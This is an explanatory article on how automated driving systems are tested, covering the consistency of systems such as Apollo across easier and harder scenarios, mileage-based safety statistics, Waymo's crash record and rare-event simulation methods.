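Both sides could get what they want if testers reported manageable and unmanageable tests separately. Every crash in a manageable test would count against the driving system, even if another road user had broken a rule. In an unmanageable test, testers would compare the impact speed with the lowest the car could have achieved. Undecided tests would go in a third group.

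Sorting the tests would take work, but testers can already do much of it with drivable areas and solvers. An easier check is to run the same test with other driving systems in the same car. If one of them gets through safely, the test is manageable.

No count described here separates avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. On the straight road, AV-Fuzzer produced about 209 violations per run that Lu and colleagues did not blame on Apollo. Some were probably unavoidable, and a careful driver might have avoided others, but nobody knows how many.

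It is also unclear whether tests with reckless drivers find faults that fairer tests miss. Lu and colleagues offer some evidence that reckless drivers aren't needed. Over all its runs, DynNPC found 20 kinds of violation caused by Apollo, including every kind that the other four tools found with less restricted traffic. But Lu and colleagues counted only violations that were Apollo's fault, so the comparison leaves out Apollo's failures to avoid other people's mistakes.

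A tester could take crashes in which another driver broke a rule, move that driver farther away until the crash was avoidable, and rerun the test. In the stop-sign example, Apollo at 10 m/s can't avoid a car that pulls out 12 m ahead, but it can stop for one 18 m ahead. If Apollo still crashed at 18 m, the original test would have pointed to a real fault. If it passed nearly all the adjusted tests, the original crashes would mostly reflect how hard the tests were.

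## Whether passing the hardest test implies passing easier ones

CCTest needs fewer tests because it treats one pass as evidence about many cases it doesn't run. For example, if Apollo merges safely from 5 m/s with the arriving vehicle 84.1 m away and the front vehicle 7.6 m beyond the merge point, the tester infers that it would also merge safely with both vehicles farther away. In July 2025, Li and colleagues reported that this inference had failed for five of the eight open driving systems they tested.

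### What the inference saves

Li and colleagues call a driving system rational if, having passed a test case, it also passes every easier one. If *S*(*c*) is the set of safe policies for *c*, a rational system that passes *c* also passes every *c*′ for which *S*(*c*) ⊆ *S*(*c*′). They borrow the word from AI research, where a rational agent takes an action it knows will achieve its goal. For a car that goes first through a merge or a crossing, only two distances matter. If a rational system goes safely at (*x*ₐ, *x_f*), it must also go safely at every (*x*ₐ′, *x_f*′) with *x*ₐ′ ≥ *x*ₐ and *x_f*′ ≥ *x_f*.

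A second property, determinacy, concerns a single run. A determinate system, restarted partway through a manoeuvre, continues it in the same way.

Together these properties would greatly reduce testing. Simulating the simplest merge with every combination of a hundred values for each of its four variables would take more than sixty years. If the system is rational, the tester needs only the hardest case for each combination of the ego vehicle's distance and speed. That leaves 10,000 cases, which take about 56 hours. If the system is also determinate, a run that starts far from the merge covers every closer state it passes through, so the tester can start every run at the greatest distance and vary only the speed. That leaves 100 cases, which take about half an hour. Grouping the speeds into intervals reduces the number further.

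A rational system can still be a bad one. Autoware stayed in its lane in every lane-change test, which is consistent but useless to a passenger. The inference from hard tests to easier ones also does not help the tester when a system fails the hard test, as every system did in at least one kind of manoeuvre.

### Failures on easier cases

Most failures occurred where a system switched from waiting to going, close to its limits. The table below shows the failures that contradict rationality, as shares of the cases tested for each manoeuvre. The first column of figures covers unsafe outcomes in cases easier than one the system had passed. The second covers cases where the system waited although it had gone safely in a harder one.

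| System | Unsafe in an easier case | Waited in an easier case |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | lane change 3.9% | merge 12.7% |
| InterFuser | merge 1.7%, lane change 3.8% | – |
| MILE | traffic lights 7.3% | – |
| Transfuser | merge 4.2% | – |
| LMDrive | merge 4.9% | – |

The table includes all four end-to-end systems but only one of the four modular systems. Apollo's 3.9% consists mainly of software failures and runs in which the car stopped between lanes, since only 0.6% of its lane changes ended in a collision.

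The count of five may be too low. In the lane-change results that Li and colleagues published in 2024, LGSVL, the driving system built into a simulator of the same name, started at 20 m/s with the arriving vehicle 26.2 m behind. It changed lanes safely when the front vehicle was 5 m ahead, but hit the arriving vehicle when the front vehicle was 10 m ahead. That fits the definition of an irrational failure, although the July table lists none for LGSVL.

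Apollo's crash at the yield sign is another case where it passed a harder test but failed an easier one. With the arriving vehicle 90 m away, Apollo merged safely when the front vehicle stood 5 to 30 m beyond the merge point. It waited when that distance was 35 to 85 m, and crashed when it was 90 m or more. A tester who had seen it merge with 5 m of room would have inferred that it could merge with 90 m. Li and colleagues class these crashes as transition failures, since they happened at the distance where Apollo switched from waiting to going.

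The arriving vehicle may explain part of this, because it was also running Apollo and was not following a script. With the front vehicle 20 m beyond the merge point, the arriving vehicle had 110 m to stop and needed 59.5 m, so it had to start braking about 40 m before the merge. With the front vehicle 90 m beyond, the arriving vehicle could pass the merge point at full speed. Moving the front vehicle away therefore gave the ego vehicle more room but also a faster car to deal with. Unlike the July definition, these tests did not hold the movements of the surrounding vehicles fixed. The crash still counts against Apollo, because a safe policy was available to it in both cases.

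The merge from 15 m/s produced the strangest pattern. With the front vehicle 80 m beyond the merge point, Apollo did the following:

| Arriving vehicle's starting distance | Apollo's decision |
|---|---|
| 60 m or less | waits |
| 65 to 85 m | goes |
| 90 to 155 m | waits |
| 160 m or more | goes |

The calculated critical distance is 103.3 m, so waiting at 90 m was reasonable but waiting at 120 m was overcautious. Nearly all of Apollo's 12.7% comes from this one starting speed.

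The explanation again involves both cars. In runs where the arriving vehicle started up to 155 m away, the ego vehicle stopped at the edge of the main road. If the arriving vehicle started at least 90 m away, it had time to shift sideways within its lane and drive past. If it started closer, it didn't have time, so it stopped before the merge and let the ego vehicle go first. Apollo's pass at 65 m therefore depended on the other driver giving up the right of way. That pass is weak evidence of how Apollo would merge at 120 m, and even weaker evidence of how it would fare at 65 m against a driver who kept going.

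The tests at traffic lights have no arriving vehicle, so an explanation that depends on one can't account for MILE's 7.3%. That figure is therefore the clearest evidence in the table that a system can pass a hard case and fail an easier one.

Li and colleagues found these failures because they ran cases far beyond the critical values. A tester who trusted the inference would have skipped most of those cases.

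### Tests that should give the same result

Testers can check a system's consistency without knowing which of two cases is harder. Two test cases are equivalent if they allow the same safe policies, and a rational system should pass both or fail both. The simplest way to make an equivalent case is to rotate all the vehicles on the map together, keeping their speeds and the distances between them the same. Li and colleagues report that driving systems can pass a case in one orientation and fail it in another. This check resembles metamorphic testing, which tests ordinary software by comparing its outputs on related inputs when the correct outputs are unknown.

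They also add vehicles that should not matter. In the LMDrive merge mentioned earlier, the first arriving vehicle started 35 m away, and the added vehicle that made LMDrive wait started 45 m away.

This example is weaker than it looks, because adding a second vehicle makes the case harder. With one arriving vehicle, the ego vehicle can safely wait for it to pass and merge directly behind it. With another vehicle 10 m farther back, that policy may lead to a crash. LMDrive went in the easier case and waited safely in the harder one, which is compatible with rationality. A considerate driver might do the same, to avoid making two cars brake.

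### Braking from 20 m/s and from 15 m/s

Let *q*₀, …, *q*ₙ be the states of the ego vehicle during a run, and *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ the states of its surroundings. The system is determinate if, for every *i*, it produces *q*ᵢ, …, *q*ₙ again when restarted in state *q*ᵢ with the surroundings *s*ᵢ, …, *s*ₙ. It can still choose between waiting and going, as long as it carries out its choice consistently.

Braking is the simplest test. Let B(*v*, *v*′) be the distance a car covers while slowing from *v* to *v*′. Braking is additive if

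B(*v*) = B(*v*, *v*′) + B(*v*′).

A car that always brakes at the same rate *b* satisfies this, because (*v*² − *v*′²)/(2*b*) + *v*′²/(2*b*) = *v*²/(2*b*). If such a car can stop for an obstacle from 20 m/s, it can also stop from every slower speed it reaches while braking, so those speeds don't need separate tests.

Apollo's braking is not additive. From 20 m/s it stops in 50.0 m. Once it has slowed to 15 m/s, it needs 20.4 m more to stop, but it needs 31.7 m if the test starts at 15 m/s. The corresponding distances are 23.6 m and 29.8 m for Autoware, and 13.8 m and 15.8 m for CARLA's built-in system. Of the eight systems, only LGSVL brakes additively, and none is determinate when accelerating.

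When a car accelerates through a yield-sign crossing, passing one test does not guarantee passing another that starts from a state along the way. CARLA's system started 11.05 m from the critical zone at 5 m/s, with the arriving vehicle 27.6 m away and the front vehicle 12.6 m beyond the zone. It accelerated through and stopped safely behind the front vehicle. After the first 2.7 m, it was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the arriving vehicle was 20.75 m away. When Li and colleagues started a new test from that state, the car accelerated less and collided with the arriving vehicle inside the zone.

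Some systems also behave differently when a test is repeated from the beginning. For the 2024 tests, Li and colleagues changed how Autoware schedules its components, switched off an option in Apollo that runs several tasks at once, and held the random settings constant in the other two systems. This made their results repeatable, but the systems as released may vary between runs.

### What the recorded state leaves out

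These comparisons describe the car only by its position and speed. A car that has slowed from 20 to 15 m/s already has its brakes fully on, while a car that starts a test at 15 m/s does not. Apollo's brakes take 1.5 seconds to build up to 6 m/s². In that time, a car starting at 15 m/s covers about 20 m, roughly the distance the car that was already braking needs to stop.

If the state also includes the current braking rate, speed and braking rate together determine how Apollo brakes next. Apollo increases its braking up to the cap and starts to release it when the speed has fallen to *a*²/4, where *a* is the current braking rate, because the gradual release reduces the speed by exactly that amount. The 2024 paper is consistent with this, since it attributes the lack of additivity to a braking rate that depends on the time since braking began.

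On this reading, the 31.7 m is not evidence of a fault in Apollo. No policy is safe in a test that starts at 15 m/s with an obstacle 20.4 m ahead, so failing Apollo on it would be a false rejection. Any real car needs time to build up its braking, so only idealised cars are additive in position and speed alone. LGSVL has this property, but it also stops from 80 km/h in less than 10 m, which no ordinary car can do.

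The omission explains only part of the difference. In July 2025, Li and colleagues compared starting to brake at 27.5 m/s with starting at 30 m/s and slowing through 27.5 m/s. Starting at 27.5 m/s took 26.0 m more for Apollo and 22.1 m more for Autoware. The limits in their code explain about 19 m and 14 m of this. A car at that speed covers the remaining 7 to 8 m in about 0.3 seconds, so a short delay before braking would explain it, but so would a genuine inconsistency.

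The same objection applies to the CARLA crossing. The original car accelerated at about 2.7 m/s² on average over its first 2.7 m, while the restarted car may have begun with no acceleration. To settle the question, a tester would have to restore the original acceleration, pedal positions and controller's internal state, then check whether the collision still occurs.

*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a planner can reproduce its behavior when it receives its full inputs. The tool records the messages that the parts of a driving system exchange during a simulated run, rebuilds the planner's inputs from them, and runs the planner alone. Tests built this way deterministically detected the same 658 collision failures as the full simulations and cut the time to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%. Because the tool replays recorded inputs, the results do not show how a planner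 would respond to a restart from a shortened description. They do suggest that testers should record more than positions and speeds.

Including more in the state makes the inference more reliable but less useful. Passing from 20 m/s then implies passing from 15 m/s only if the brakes are already fully on. The case a tester would care about, a car at 15 m/s whose driver first sees the obstacle at that moment, needs its own test. For an end-to-end network that takes earlier camera images into account, the state would include those images too, and testers could hardly list such states, let alone test them all.

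### Covering a range of speeds

Speed intervals are meant to handle the last variable, the ego vehicle's speed. In the earlier example, with Apollo starting 20 m from the merge, one pair of distances (124 m and 23 m) was manageable at every speed from 5 to 10 m/s. Li and colleagues argue that for a rational and determinate system, passing the tests at the two ends of an interval covers every speed in between.

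A coverage ratio measures how much the intervals miss. Each pair of distances is a point on a plane. Some pairs allow safe progress from at least one speed in the range, and some of those are large enough for a whole interval. The coverage ratio is the area of the second group divided by the area of the first.

In the Apollo example, the critical values are 124 m and 15 m at the lowest speed, and 100 m and 23 m at the highest. With distances up to 320 m, the single interval covers about 87% of the area. Splitting it at 7.5 m/s raises the coverage to about 95%, but requires testing one more starting speed.

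The percentage covered depends on the distance limits the tester chooses for the plane. With limits of 200 m for the arriving vehicle and 100 m for the front vehicle, the single interval covers only about 70%, although the tests are the same. The area it misses lies along the edge, where the hardest cases are. A high percentage can therefore simply mean that the plane contains many easy cases.

The argument also has a gap, because rationality compares cases in which the ego vehicle starts from the same place at the same speed, so it does not connect a test at 5 m/s with one at 7 m/s. The calculation proves that a safe policy exists at 7 m/s, but not that the driving system will choose it. The Apollo merges give reason to doubt that it will. Apollo had crashes from a standstill, none from 5 or 10 m/s, and the odd alternation between going and waiting from 15 m/s. According to the 2024 paper,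 problems can disappear and others emerge as the starting speed rises.

### Building systems that can be tested

Li and colleagues conclude that developers should design driving systems to be rational and determinate from the start. In 2024 they argued for using traditional methods to make decisions and limiting AI to perception. In July 2025 they wrote that it seems possible, at least in theory, to design traditional systems to be rational, but that it is hard to see how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end system.

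The industry is moving the other way, as end-to-end learning displaces modular designs. The comparison of eight systems gives the advice some support, since all four end-to-end systems failed easier cases. But a modular design is not enough to prevent such failures. Apollo is modular and also failed easier cases, and the published verdicts suggest that LGSVL did too. The study may be a poor guide to commercial networks, because it tested open research and development software and its end-to-end systems are slow.

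Developers can gain some of the benefit while keeping end-to-end networks. Waymo already puts an independent layer behind its large models to check each proposed path. If such a layer let the car enter a junction only when the current distances exceeded the critical values, the decision to go would follow the same rule whatever the network proposed. This would have prevented Apollo's crash at the yield sign. The layer could not make the car go when the network proposed waiting, so irrational waiting would remain. It would also be no more reliable than the perception that supplies the distances.

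Testers can also check whether each system that passes the hardest test passes easier ones by running easier cases chosen at random. If 3.9% of the easier cases fail, as in Apollo's lane changes, about 75 random cases give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. At InterFuser's 1.7% failure rate for merges, the tester needs about 175. At twenty seconds a case, either check takes an hour or less for each manoeuvre and starting state. If no case fails, the tester can claim, for example, that fewer than 2% of the easier cases fail, but not that all of them pass.

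Search methods and fuzzers do not need the inference, because they report only the failures they find, and those failures are real however the system behaves in harder or easier cases. They can also find failures far from the critical values, where a tester relying on rationality would not look. But inconsistent systems make searching harder too. A genetic algorithm works best when similar test cases have similar results, and in the merge from 15 m/s, moving the arriving vehicle from 85 m to 90 m was enough to reverse Apollo's decision.

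## What test results say about risk on public roads

In the lane-change tests described earlier, 0.6% of Apollo's runs ended in a collision. That is a share of the cases that Li and colleagues put on their grid, not of the lane changes a car makes in traffic. To estimate risk, a tester also has to know how often each situation arises. If situation *i* arises *n*ᵢ times per million miles, and the car crashes in a share *p*ᵢ of those encounters, the expected number of crashes per million miles is

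*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + *n*₃*p*₃ + …

Calculated tests, searches and fuzzers all give information about the *p*ᵢ, but none gives the *n*ᵢ. Some researchers estimate the whole sum statistically, by counting crashes over real miles or by drawing tests from a model of ordinary traffic. Li, Sifakis and their colleagues think that most ordinary miles test very little, and that testers learn more from a few well-chosen kinds of encounter.

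### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their report for the research organisation RAND, *Driving to Safety*, used the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark.

The easiest case is a fleet that never kills anyone. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the fleet's rate is no higher than the benchmark, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

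*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

Real fleets will have some fatal crashes. If a fleet's death rate equaled the benchmark, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and record about 96 deaths to measure that rate to within 20%.

The estimate of 11 billion miles answers another question: how far must a fleet drive to show that it is safer than human drivers, if it really is 20% safer? Let *H* be the human death rate and *λ* the fleet's. The required distance is

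*n* = *λ* · ((1.645 + 0.842)/(*H* − *λ*))².

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If *H* is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and *λ* is 0.872, *n* is about 11.3 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars roughly 500 years to drive.

The result depends heavily on the 20% improvement. For a fleet 80% safer than human drivers, about 580 million miles would be enough. The result also depends on counting only deaths. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate, so showing a 20% lower injury rate takes only about 160 million miles. The formula also treats every mile as equally risky and the fleet's death rate as constant, although developers keep changing the software and where it drives.

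### The largest fleet's crash record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving project had test-driven about 1.3 million miles. That project became Waymo. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. These figures include crashes that other road users caused.

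The record is strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and 271.3 million miles is just short of what Kalra and Paddock's formula requires even for a fleet with no deaths.

The comparison has other limits. Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. The human figures leave out freeways, and none of the five areas has much snow. The human average also includes drunk and tired drivers, so a car can do better than average and still drive worse than an attentive person.

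*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, covered about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Until a rule change in 2025, driverless operators had to report even minor scrapes, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

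IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo's record therefore doesn't show how safe other driverless fleets are.

### Estimating risk from fewer tests

A crash record comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release a new version of the software. Importance sampling can estimate the crash rate in simulation before the release. The tester makes rare situations common in the tests, then corrects the estimate to account for this.

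Suppose one merge in 1,000 on real roads is tight, and the car crashes in one tight merge in 50 and in no other merges. Its true crash rate is then 2 in 100,000 merges. A tester who simulates 100,000 merges with the same share of tight ones will see about two crashes, too few for a reliable estimate of that rate.

If the tester instead makes half of the merges tight, 2,000 tests include 1,000 tight merges and produce about 20 crashes. Tight merges are now 500 times as common as on the road, so each crash counts as 1/500, or 0.002, of a crash. The estimated rate is

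20 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.00002,

which is 2 in 100,000. To see 20 crashes in ordinary traffic, the tester would have to simulate a million merges.

In general, each test gets the weight *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the probability of case *x* on the road and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the tests. The estimate is only as accurate as *f*. If one merge in 500 were tight, the true crash rate would be twice the estimate, and nothing in the simulator would reveal the error.

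The method also works badly if the car fails where the tester does not expect it to. Suppose the car also crashes in one ordinary merge in 200,000. The 1,000 ordinary merges in the test will almost certainly include no such crash, so the estimate will be about 20% too low. If one does end in a crash, that crash will have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to about 40 times the true rate.

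Subset simulation estimates a crash rate without the tester having to know in advance which cases are dangerous. The tester draws 1,000 cases from ordinary traffic, scores how dangerous each run was and keeps the worst 10%. Small random changes to these produce 1,000 new cases that are at least as dangerous as the mildest one kept, in proportions that still match how often such cases occur on the road. The tester repeats the selection until enough cases end in a crash to measure their share. If that takes five rounds of selection and 10% of the final cases crash, the estimated crash rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, from about 6,000 runs. But the danger score has to rise as cases get closer to a crash, so the method could miss a failure like Apollo's crash at 90 m, with safe runs at 80 m and 100 m.

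Risk is harder to estimate for a long drive among many vehicles, because the weights multiply. If the tester makes the traffic's actions 10% more or less likely than in reality at each of 100 steps, the weight of a run can reach 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000, and a few runs dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues (2023), in a *Nature* paper on dense reinforcement learning, trained the surrounding vehicles to drive normally except at a few selected moments, when they behave dangerously. Steps with normal driving don't change the run's weight.

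Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because nearly all the training data consists of moments when nothing dangerous could happen. Feng and colleagues used dense reinforcement learning, which removes those moments and joins the rest, so the network learned only from critical ones. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles. Their tests estimated the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test traffic.

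### Miles without conflicts

Li and colleagues accept that testing on public roads is necessary but argue that it does not effectively cover rare and complicated incidents. A reckless driving system and a careful one will both get through a mile of empty road. Total mileage also doesn't show which faults remain or how the car would do in a city with different roads.

This is a good argument against small fleets and against simulated miles in quiet traffic, but it is weaker against a fleet as large as Waymo's. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. Those miles must have contained a great many conflicts.

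### Why a short list of situations might be enough

The case for testing only a few kinds of encounter comes from *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024). It contains the proof that Li and colleagues rely on when they treat a journey as a chain of encounters. The proof sorts all encounters into three types: following a road, merging (which includes changing lanes) and crossing.

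On a road, the proof rests on a condition that the car preserves at every step. Suppose the car is driving at speed *v* and must be able to stop within a distance *d*, so B(*v*) ≤ *d*. In the next time step it may change its speed by Δ*v* and cover a distance Δ*d* only if

Δ*d* + B(*v* + Δ*v*) ≤ *d*.

The car can then still stop within the remaining distance, so a car that could stop at the start can always stop. The same reasoning works for speed limits. In Bozga and Sifakis's example, the limit drops to 50 km/h after 40 m. A car doing 60 km/h can slow down in time, unless it first accelerates hard for a second. At 90 km/h, the car is already going too fast to comply. When merging or crossing, the car first slows as if it had to stop, then speeds up again when it can leave the situation safely.

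Bozga and Sifakis show that a car that drives safely in each type of situation also drives safely throughout the journey if the transitions between situations meet certain timing conditions. For example, if Apollo leaves a junction at 11.1 m/s, the next yield sign must come into view at least 20 m ahead, because Apollo needs that distance to stop.

The proof assumes that a separate perception module describes the surroundings correctly, that other road users obey the rules, and that the only obstacles are vehicles and signals. It also assumes that the car follows a policy that is safe in every situation of each type. Tests can't establish this last assumption for an existing driving system, because they cover only some of the situations and a system that passes a hard case may still fail an easier one, as five of the eight systems that Li and colleagues tested did. The proof is therefore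 a good reason to test these types of encounter, but passing the tests does not prove that a system is safe.

If all the premises held, the car would never cause a crash. Most of the remaining risk would come from situations that violate them.

### What the calculated tests leave out

Waymo's figures give a rough idea of how much these omissions matter. The table compares injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

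| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles moving sideways | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| All types, including others | about 1,020 | about 180 |

CCTest's merges, lane changes and crossings correspond roughly to intersection and sideways crashes. These make up a little under half of the human total but only 15% of Waymo's, and almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions. A developer whose cars are already good at junctions would therefore need other tests to find most of the remaining risk.

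Pedestrians and cyclists account for about 15% of the human total, and CCTest has no test for either. A pedestrian can stop or turn around almost at once, so a tester can't calculate a worst case from a speed limit and a lane.

The tests of modular systems also left out perception errors, and the end-to-end systems had to recognise other vehicles only in simulated images. Practitioners in the study by Song and colleagues had seen real perception systems partly or completely miss pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background.

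The tests assume nominal conditions, so they leave out drivers who break the rules, construction sites and flat tyres. Many of the intersection crashes in the table probably involved someone who broke a rule, so CCTest covers fewer of these crashes than the crash type suggests.

A simulated car may not behave like the real one. Apollo's stopping distance of 59.5 m from 80 km/h assumes the tyres have enough grip to brake at 6 m/s². If a wet road allowed only 4 m/s², the car would need about 73 m. A gap of 60 m at the yield sign, which CCTest counts as manageable, would then end in a crash if the arriving vehicle had to stop under the same braking limit. Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by using a real car on a real track, although the vehicles around it were still simulated.

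### What practitioners thought of CCTest

In the May 2026 review by Song and colleagues, practitioners at a carmaker assessed CCTest alongside other research methods. The researchers searched four databases for work on the carmaker's two top-rated questions and selected 17 of 1,389 papers. They summarized each paper in a sentence stating what to do, in which situation and for what purpose. At a workshop, they showed these summaries to 21 practitioners, including engineers, system architects and testers, and asked how useful each method would be at the company.

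The practitioners considered CCTest highly valuable and close to work they were already doing. They explained that driving systems differ most clearly near the limits of what is safe, for example where only emergency braking might prevent a collision. That makes CCTest useful for comparing two versions of the software, which doesn't require knowing how often such situations arise.

The practitioners, who all worked for one company, based this opinion on a description of the method, not on using it. They gave no scores, and Song and colleagues warn that different people may have commented on different papers. The practitioners also liked most of the other methods and called a genetic search tool highly useful.

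The company already uses both approaches. The practitioners said that techniques like subset simulation struggle when a scenario has many variables. They also combine recorded traffic with coverage targets, but had no settled way to decide how much coverage is enough or what a given level of coverage implies about safety. They worried about the difference between simulation and real roads, and the question of how to validate simulators scored 4.20 out of 5, behind only the two questions that the review set out to answer.
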